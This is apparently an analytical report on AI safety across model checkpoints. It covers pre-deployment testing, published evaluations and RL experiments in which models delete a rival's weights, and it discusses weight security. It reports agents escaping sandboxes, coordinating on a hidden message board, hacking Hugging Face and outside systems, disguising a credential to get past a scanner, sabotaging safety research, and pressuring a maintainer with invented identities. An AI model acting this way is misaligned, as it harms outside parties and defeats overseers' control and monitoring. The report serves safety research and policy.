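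Anthropic used automated monitoring to estimate how common this behaviour was. In the table, a completion is one model response, and a transcript is a whole session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

| Behaviour | How often | In the final model? |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around restrictions to finish a task | Under 0.01% of completions | Yes, to a lesser extent |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 0.0002% of completions | No clear case |
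| Putting confidential material on web pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of completions | Yes |
| Covering up a broken rule | Under one in a million transcripts | No clear case |
| Trying to trick an AI judge with planted instructions | Fewer than 10 cases | None found |

These rates are tiny, but a company's staff and their AI agents can produce many completions. At a rate of 0.0002%, ten million completions would include about 20 cases.

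On every test that isolated a model's inclinations from its abilities, all the versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than Opus 4.6, which it was already selling. Anthropic therefore doesn't think the earlier versions were less well behaved than Opus 4.6. It attributes the extra incidents mainly to the new model's capability, and to a lesser extent to somewhat worse behaviour in the earlier versions. The new model could do more damage when it went wrong, and because it was so reliable, staff gave it more permissions and checked on it less.

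An interim model can therefore be more hazardous than the current public model even if it misbehaves less often. A developer that compared only rates of misbehaviour would have missed the hazard.

### A day of testing before internal use

Anthropic expected from early in training that Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, the company kept a model out of its internal programming tools for 24 hours while staff tested it. METR had recommended something close to this a year earlier.

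The team ran about a dozen kinds of test at once. They replayed a week of staff requests to coding agents, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The model refused, even under pressure. However, the team found that it sometimes invented steps it hadn't carried out, and that it was better than its predecessor at completing a covert task without a monitor noticing. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

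The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which was found only by monitoring after staff began using the model. Anthropic gives several reasons. The program that generates test scenarios does not simulate very long sessions well, and the worst behaviour was too rare to appear in a small number of sessions. Only a small group of testers used the model, so it was given fewer kinds of work than it would be in general use. Because the testers had only a day, they concentrated on blatant failures.

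Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with practice runs on even earlier snapshots and more tests inside its real tools. Longer testing would help with the rare cases, but the lack of realism is harder to fix. The surest way to see how a model behaves in thousands of long sessions on real systems is to run them, which gives the model a chance to do harm.

### How much the final version improved

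Anthropic measured the change in a simulation where the model has to finish a difficult job under time pressure, with no human to ask and an easy but destructive way out. The final Mythos Preview took destructive action in 0.3% of runs, less often than an early version or any of the three older Claude models in the comparison. A separate audit looked for cases in which a model did something reckless and did not fully admit it to the user, and found none in the final version.

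Outside testers gave each of two unreleased checkpoints of a new model the record of an AI agent that had begun to compromise a piece of safety research, and asked it to carry on. The earlier checkpoint actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%. Both rates were higher than those of the model's predecessors, Opus 4.6 (3%) and Sonnet 4.6 (4%). When the tests started from a clean record, the testers found no sabotage, but they warned that the models might have recognised that these were tests.

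The absence of clear cover-ups in the final model is encouraging, but such rare events are hard to rule out. Suppose the final model still covered up a broken rule once in every million transcripts. The chance of finding no case in a million transcripts would be

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

Even if the monitoring caught every case, it would take about three million clean transcripts to bring that chance down to 5%.

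Anthropic acknowledges that these tendencies "do not appear to be completely absent". In their feedback on the final model, staff most often said that it kept working on a task when it should have waited for a person. Anthropic urged its outside partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that would be hard to reverse.

### When Olmo 3 begins to recognise harmful requests

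Outsiders can't run their own tests on Anthropic's checkpoints, but the Allen Institute published those of Olmo 3. Maruyama and Pace studied when Olmo 3 starts to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. They used 39 checkpoints of the version with 7 billion weights, from the random initial weights to the finished instruction-following model.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. Maruyama and Pace fed every checkpoint harmful prompts of seven kinds, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations, along with ordinary harmless ones. They recorded the numbers at one layer, averaged them for each group, and subtracted:

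d = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The result, d, is a direction in the model's internal space, and prompts further along it get higher harmfulness scores. To check the scores, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored above a randomly chosen harmless one, which would happen half the time by chance.

At first, even the checkpoint with random weights seemed to do very well, though it had learned nothing, because the harmful and harmless prompts could be told apart by their words alone. When an AI model reworded the prompts, the early scores for some kinds of harm fell from about 90% to between 60% and 80%. The researchers then tried matched prompts, in which each harmless prompt was a harmful one with only the harmful content replaced. On these, the untrained checkpoint scored close to chance, and the scores rose more or less steadily with training. Tests with only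 the original prompts would have suggested that the distinction was there from the beginning.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a direction from one checkpoint to the finished model's internal numbers and measured whether the model refused more often. Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to make it write nonsense. Directions from about step 100,000 onward, in a pretraining run of more than 900,000 steps, changed the refusal rate predictably but modestly. Directions from after instruction tuning had a much stronger effect. The researchers tried only six checkpoints, so the timing is rough.

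Pushing the finished model towards "harmful" made it refuse more, sometimes almost everything, but didn't make it behave badly. The direction therefore seems to represent the harmfulness of a request rather than a wish to do harm. A base model may represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Maruyama and Pace caution that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Pushing the other way reduced refusals only a little, which suggests that other things also trigger them.

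The study suggests that a late pretraining checkpoint already separates harmful requests from harmless ones before anyone has trained it to refuse. This may partly explain why a thousand examples of refusals had such a large effect on s1.1-32B in the *Safety Tax* experiment. The study doesn't measure what any of the checkpoints would do if someone asked for help with a crime.

### Robots that improved at hazardous tasks

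The assumption that earlier checkpoints are weaker is sometimes right. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *HazardArena* with four models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction.

The researchers fine-tuned all four on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, then tested them in simulation on those tasks and on hazardous counterparts that require similar movements. In one pair, the safe task is to put a power bank on a tray and the hazardous one is to put it on a stove. The training included no hazardous tasks or refusals.

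The table gives success rates at an early and a final checkpoint for one hazardous task, pouring a flammable liquid near a flame or hot surface. The last column gives the final checkpoint's success rate on the matching safe task.

| Robot model | Hazardous task, early | Hazardous task, final | Safe twin, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 6% | 5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 1% | 19% | 21% |
| NORA | 2% | 18% | 21% |
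| π0 | 1% | 31% | 30% |

The early checkpoints could hardly do anything, safe or dangerous. As the models learned to pour, they became about equally good at pouring safely and dangerously. The other tasks generally followed the same pattern. The finished π0 also showed it when the team ran the model on a real robot arm with harmless stand-ins, completing on average 46% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones.

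A robot may fail at a hazardous task because it is refusing or just because it dropped something, so the researchers also counted how often each model reached the point where the harm was about to happen. On a task that contaminates a dog's bowl, π0 succeeded in 29% of runs, compared with 36% of runs of the safe version. But it reached the critical point in 72% of the hazardous runs and only 65% of the safe ones. Its lower success rate therefore came from fumbling more often at the end, not from holding back. Testers of language models face the same ambiguity when an early checkpoint gives a poor answer to a dangerous question.

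These early checkpoints were taken when the models had barely learned the tasks. But a model that Anthropic calls an early version can be much further along in training. Outside testers had an early snapshot of Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack on a company's network, which they estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours. The snapshot was the first frontier model to complete the attack.

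### What a before-and-after comparison can't settle

If a late checkpoint behaves better than an early one, it is tempting to credit the safety training in between. But the measured difference combines several things:

measured change = effect of safety training + effect of all other training + effect of changes to the test

With Opus 4, Anthropic restored the missing data and made several other rounds of changes, so nobody can tell from the two results how much the data contributed. With Mythos Preview, it adjusted the training at several points while the model was also becoming more capable. Greater capability can reduce bad behaviour, for example by helping the model foresee side effects, and Anthropic thinks this accounts for some of the improvement over older models.

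To isolate the effect of one step, a developer can train two copies of the same checkpoint identically except for that step, then test both. Chen, Gao and colleagues did something close to this when they added an equal number of automatically generated refusals to the robots' safe demonstrations and kept the other settings the same. π0's average success rate on hazardous tasks was 33% without the refusals and 4% with them, while its success rate on safe tasks stayed at 36%. The remaining failures came mostly from twins that look alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. This comparison is much better evidence that the refusals worked than any difference between an early and a late checkpoint of a single run.

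The tests can also favour the later model. Anthropic built some of its scenarios from real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or earlier versions of Mythos Preview had misbehaved. It acknowledges that a new model that misbehaved just as badly in different situations would look better than it should, though it doesn't think the effect was large here. The final model may also have recognised some of the tests. Anthropic estimated from the model's internal activity that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The company had not applied this method to earlier models, so there is no way to tell whether this became more common during training.

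Companies also choose which checkpoints to test and which results to publish. Andon Labs, an outside tester, ran an earlier version of Mythos Preview in a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. The model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Anthropic could not provide the final model for the same test, and said it regretted this. Other companies may publish less. When Opus 4 came out, Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing model cards.

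When only some checkpoints are tested, good results are less conclusive than bad ones. Apollo's findings established that one snapshot of Opus 4 was unsafe to use, whatever the other snapshots were like. A clean result for one checkpoint gives much less reassurance about another saved a week earlier, particularly if a dataset was missing from training at the time.

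## Incidents during development and evaluation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it might never have received any safety training scheduled for just before release. Anthropic searched its own records that month and found that Claude models had also broken into real systems during tests.

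Models can therefore harm outsiders before release. It is much less clear that final safety training would have prevented the harm, because finished models also took part.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to write a working attack on software with a known flaw. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block such work in its products, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation and without internet access. But the agents could all download software packages from the same internal server, and trouble with that server had started two months earlier.

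- **8 to 26 May.** Agents in training runs tried to reach the internet through the server and left notes for one another on it. By 26 May some had got online. An internal team noticed part of this at about the same time.
- **26 June to 7 July.** Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The server failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
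- **8 to 13 July.** Agents found another way online and set up a new message board. From 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems, using passwords and keys that people had left exposed on the internet along with flaws in the site's own software. They took some private data and four private collections of source code.
- **16 to 21 July.** Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI investigated a separate alert on 19 July, found the connection the next day and made it public on 21 July.

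The internal prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it. The prototype did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol was involved too. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran its own code on a Hugging Face server by repeating a method that another agent had found, and others read small amounts of private data.

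The clean-up showed that checkpoints can be hard to track. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on this family of internal models and locked down the weights. Six days later it shut down another checkpoint in the family, which had been in light use. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies it could find in their original locations.

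### Seven hundred agents and a check that didn't exist

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

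Many of these agents had an impossible task, because the flaw they had to exploit couldn't be used in the way the test required. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents given more time to work were also more likely to join the board.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer code for any task. They assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

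METR's account has limits. The transcripts were so long that its researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

### Did training or evaluation cause it?

The break-in happened during evaluation runs, which measure a model without changing its weights. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour, which suggests the break-in was not just an accident in testing.

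In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the setup to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to change the time shown on a social media post, but the website offered no way to do so. It took control of the machine and changed the time from there, which also earned a reward. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the prototype. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply over a training run.

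The prototype had also trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. Its agents set up the new board in July.

OpenAI's report is inconsistent about which early events belonged to training. Its main text places the first note on the board, from 12 May, in a training run, while the timeline at the end describes the missing file as part of the agent's evaluation. METR couldn't resolve this because its investigation excluded the earlier training incidents and dealt mostly with 7 to 13 July. The claim that training encouraged the behaviour therefore rests on OpenAI's analysis. The claim is probably right, since a company has little reason to invent evidence that its training rewarded cheating.

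The most likely explanation is that training strengthened the habit and evaluation gave the model a chance to act on it. Both happened before any release, so the distinction between them matters more for deciding what to fix than for judging whether a final round of safety training would have come in time.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the company had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

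- An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, the month before the finished model's release, after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with the fictional target of its exercise, which had a similar name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
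- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into other people's accounts and stopped once it realised that they were real.

In every case Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal for these tests. Anthropic could reach two of the organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

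Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After a closer look, Anthropic decided it had trusted what Claude wrote too much. It now sees two faults in the models themselves. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

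The evidence for this diagnosis is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from chosen points in its session and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the outside systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single results from the session to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real, so the model could read the evidence correctly.

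Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. The internal research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic then rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful on real systems, or they might reason their way to the same mistake Mythos 5 made.

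Anthropic found no single cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in some RL runs but did not become more common as the runs went on, unlike the probing at OpenAI.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. The investigation is separate from METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from the same autumn, which relied only on Anthropic's August report. It is also separate from METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

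### A model that kept going

OpenAI had trouble with a persistent model before the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI doesn't say whether this model is related to the prototype.

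During one internal test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's chat system. But the public benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them there. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries used the idea.

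In another case, the model searched for other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it from using a login credential, the model disguised the credential and tried again. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that evaluates a whole session instead of each action separately, and gave users more ways to see what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

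After restoring limited access, OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since. On the same day, its security staff found evidence linking the company's agents to the Hugging Face attack. Both findings can be true because the attack came from research evaluations. OpenAI acknowledges that it had monitored models' written reasoning mainly in internal programming work and less thoroughly in research runs.

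### Would a final safety pass have helped?

A capability test involves running the model, so the chance p from the earlier risk formula is 1 however well the company protects the file. A safety pass after the test can't reduce harm done during it, though the same model might still have behaved badly if the pass had come first.

In another case in the table, Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models.

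| Case | Model | Status of the model | Route to the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Internal prototype | Not meant for release | Agents broke through restrictions |
| Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol | Commercial model | Agents broke through restrictions |
| Anthropic, January | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early checkpoint | Left open by mistake |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Production model | Left open by mistake |
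| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Production model | Left open by mistake |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Internal | Left open by mistake |
| UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | Production model | Open on purpose |

Finished models appear in more than half of the rows. The AISI case is especially hard to attribute to unfinished training. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model was running without its general-release safeguards.

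Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in one run Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the session from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. So training can make a large difference to this behaviour, but completing its training didn't make Mythos 5 safe.

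External safeguards have better evidence behind them. OpenAI built a new test of how readily its models break into systems outside their task. Running the models with the software and standing instructions from its products could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100, with no change to their training. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. Both results come from the companies themselves, and OpenAI calls some of its experiments preliminary. However, tests of a model's full ability have to run without such safeguards.

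Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Removing direct internet access was not enough at OpenAI, where agents broke through a shared service instead.

There is some evidence for safety training too. Anthropic found that adding more alignment tasks to RL reduced biased reasoning, and its newer models did better in the simulation. But these changes came during the main training or between models, so they don't isolate the effect of a final pass. The early Opus 4.6 checkpoint would be the most useful for measuring that effect, since the finished version is available to test against it. Anthropic has so far studied that incident less than the other three, which were the only ones its main experiments covered.

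### Tempting models during training

A controlled experiment can show more directly whether models misbehave during training. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure harmful actions that training doesn't reward. They used RL to train eight models on ordinary programming problems, rewarding code that passed the tests. They also changed the system prompt to give each model a reason to do something harmful with its code.

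One prompt describes a developer named Bob, whose achievements will all count for nothing if another team's new model is deployed. It also says where that model is stored. In a sample answer, the model being prompted solves the programming problem correctly but slips in a command that deletes the new model's weights.

The researchers wrote 108 prompts at three levels. Some told the model to misbehave, some hinted at it, and some gave only background information, as in Bob's case. The table shows how often a training run included at least one harmful act.

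| What the prompt gave | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Range for the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit instruction | 100% | 20.8% to 91.7% |
| A hint | 85.6% | 5.8% to 49.4% |
| Background only | 74.4% | 3.3% to 29.2% |

The 74.4% is an outlier. A run counts as risky if a single harmful act occurs anywhere in it, so the figure doesn't mean that the model misbehaved in three quarters of its answers. If each run contained 1,000 independent answers, a harmful rate of 0.14% per answer would make about 75% of runs count as risky. This is still a reasonable way to measure the danger of irreversible acts, since deleting a file once is enough to lose it.

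The models that wrote out their reasoning first did better than most when the background information was in the prompt, apparently because they concentrated on the programming problem and ignored the rest. That protection disappeared when they had to search a folder for the problem and found the background information in a file called "important_msg.txt". For the smaller of the two Qwen models tested this way, the background-only rate rose from 3.3% to 84.2%.

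Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the background into extra pretraining documents instead of the prompt. When it made up 10% of the documents, it had no visible effect. At 30% or more, Llama began to misbehave during later RL, and in three of four scenarios it eventually did so in every run. Few real datasets would contain so much text on one subject unless someone had poisoned them.

In the experiment most relevant to a final safety pass, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models before RL on 100 refusals of harmful questions and 100 normal answers to harmless ones. This clearly reduced harmful acts in two Qwen models but hardly helped Llama. Training on harmful answers slightly increased harmful acts in the Qwen models and, unexpectedly, reduced them in Llama. Refusal training may therefore do little to stop a model misbehaving with tools, even if it comes early enough. However,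 100 refusals is a tiny set, and a larger or better-designed one could work better.

The share of harmful answers also depended on what the reward measured. In a longer run, the researchers explicitly told Llama to leak data. When they rewarded only correct code, the share quickly fell to a low level, because Llama tended to write purely harmful code that failed the tests. When they also rewarded following instructions, the share rose during training. A more capable model might be able to write code that both passes the tests and leaks data.

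All eight models are small, with 4 to 14 billion weights, and most of the prompts come close to inviting misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues expect such behaviour to be sporadic in current training because it needs these special conditions. They also found that several open-source programs for this kind of training run code that the model writes without a sandbox.

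## Theft, release and deletion of stored weights

Once someone outside a company has a copy of a model, nothing the company does to its own models affects that copy. RAND wrote in 2024 that there was "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

One was Meta's LLaMA. Meta was sharing the weights with researchers who applied for them, and by early March 2023 a copy was circulating online. The other, which became known as Miqu, was an old model from the French company Mistral that leaked after Mistral had moved on to newer ones.

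### The Miqu leak

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face. A link to the files appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, so people soon guessed where it came from. Some suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, since the company often released models with little warning.

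Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked the files, which were a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had built the model quickly to start working with a few selected customers. It retrained Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its full computing cluster, and finished the pretraining on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first language model.

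The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the leaked model, though old, did at least as well in most early tests as Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time. In some tests it beat Mistral Medium, a model the company hadn't published. Enthusiasts ran these tests informally in the first few days, so the exact ranking is doubtful.

Mistral could delete its own copy of the old model or give it more safety training, but neither would change the Miqu files on other people's computers.

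The watermark might have helped the company trace the leak, but it couldn't stop anyone from running the model. Mistral doesn't seem to have tried to get the files taken down. Mensch only left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". By then someone had converted the compressed files into an uncompressed version, and people were talking about fine-tuning it.

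The leak probably added little danger, because Mistral had already published a model of similar ability. But a more dangerous model could leak the same way. The leak took no hacking, because Mistral had given the model to customers and relied on them to keep it secure.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft or leak of weights from a leading AI company in 2025 or 2026. Even the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which stores model files for many developers, exposed datasets and login credentials rather than weights, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

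In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, but not the hacking teams of a capable government. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reported that the ratings came from two unnamed people and that Reuters couldn't verify them. Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with government, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection.

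If the ratings are right, both companies are at least one level below what Apollo Research recommended for when internal models can replace a top AI researcher.

Companies have also complained about distillation, a different kind of copying. In September 2026, US agencies said that six AI firms based in China had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). This kind of distillation works only on a model the copier can query, normally the finished one behind its safeguards, so it doesn't give anyone the earlier checkpoints on the company's disks.

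The lack of confirmed thefts is limited evidence that none have occurred. RAND noted that the most advanced hacking groups usually go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A company might also not notice the theft of an old checkpoint, particularly if it had lost track of the file.

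### Fewer copies in fewer places

RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, was the first detailed public account of what protecting weights would take. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's computers
- using stolen or guessed passwords
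- breaking the access control system itself
- going around the main defences, for example through a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- reaching protected networks, for example by wiretapping
- physical break-ins
- attacks through suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting staff

Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. RAND gives the example of a company with otherwise comprehensive security that has an extra copy of its weights somewhere less secure, where an attacker can take it.

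The table shows which attackers each of RAND's five levels should stop and some of the level's storage requirements. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Storage of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Keep weights inside the organisation and log access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights on servers only, and track every copy on the network |
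| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Manage storage centrally, and let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolate the storage, and limit in hardware how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND considered level 5 impossible in 2024 and thought that reaching it would probably need government help.

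RAND advised companies to gather all copies of their weights onto a limited number of monitored systems as early as level 2, because many other controls don't work until they have done so. For example, a company can't restrict access to a checkpoint that a researcher copied to another server and forgot about.

Limiting how fast data can leave a network helps protect weights because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, and a thief who could send out only one megabyte per second would need about 23 days to steal it. Compressing the weights to 2 bits each first would cut that to about three days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns about this sort of attack. A heavily compressed copy may perform worse, but Miqu shows that a compressed model can still be very good.

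RAND's experts disagreed about these limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would barely hinder legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt that work. The experts also disagreed about whether weights could be secure without reducing the number of people with access to the low tens. Some thought this was essential, and others thought it unnecessary or unworkable.

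Old checkpoints should be easier to protect than current models. RAND assumed that a commercial model must always be online, which limits how far a company can isolate it. An old checkpoint doesn't need to be available immediately, so the company could keep it on a disconnected system and require two people to approve each use, though this would somewhat inconvenience researchers.

The difficulty is deciding which files deserve this treatment. Anthropic told Axios, for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions of models that it doesn't intend to release. Testing each of their checkpoints for dangerous abilities would be a lot of work. RAND suggested that companies could apply security measures by default to potentially risky models they haven't assessed yet, which seems the right rule for checkpoints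 too.

### Anthropic's security push

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security and gave this work priority over research where necessary. The company had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's staff were also running so many AI agents that the old ways of controlling and monitoring access were no longer suitable.

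Two of the changes directly affect stored weights. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access is always active, so anyone who steals an account with it can use those permissions at any time. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so an intruder who reaches a checkpoint still has to find a permitted way to send it out.

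These measures protect an early checkpoint as well as a finished model if both are stored on the secured systems. They also make it harder for a model to copy its own weights to outside systems. Anthropic now treats such copying as a risk alongside theft by people.

Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features until they had met set targets, which most teams did by early summer. But Anthropic hasn't said how many accounts still have standing access, so outsiders can't judge how much the risk fell. The reported rating of level 3 or just below came out months after this work, although the assessments may be older.

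### Publishing checkpoints on purpose

Some developers publish their checkpoints because researchers learn a lot from them. In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a family of 16 models with 154 checkpoints each. EleutherAI trained models of different sizes on the same text in the same order, so researchers can look up the text used up to any checkpoint. If a model can reproduce a passage, they can find out how soon after training on it the model began to do so, and whether larger models memorise it sooner.

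The Allen Institute's checkpoints serve the same purpose for more recent models. Maruyama and Pace needed them to study when Olmo 3 begins to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because the finished model doesn't contain a record of its earlier states.

Open weights can also help people defend themselves. When Hugging Face was investigating the July attack, the guardrails on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus, misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, so it used open-weight models instead. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. Some signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the Hugging Face case shows a real benefit.

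The drawback of releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. After outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but anyone who preferred the old one could keep it.

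Casper and colleagues suggest staged release, in which a developer gives partial access first and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. This makes sense for checkpoints too. A developer could publish the finished model first and release the earlier ones if a few months pass without serious trouble.

As with theft, the earlier checkpoints add little danger if the finished model has only refusal training, and much more if the developer relied on unlearning. A developer that wants to publish a series of checkpoints would do better to filter the training data from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*.

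### Old checkpoints as a remedy

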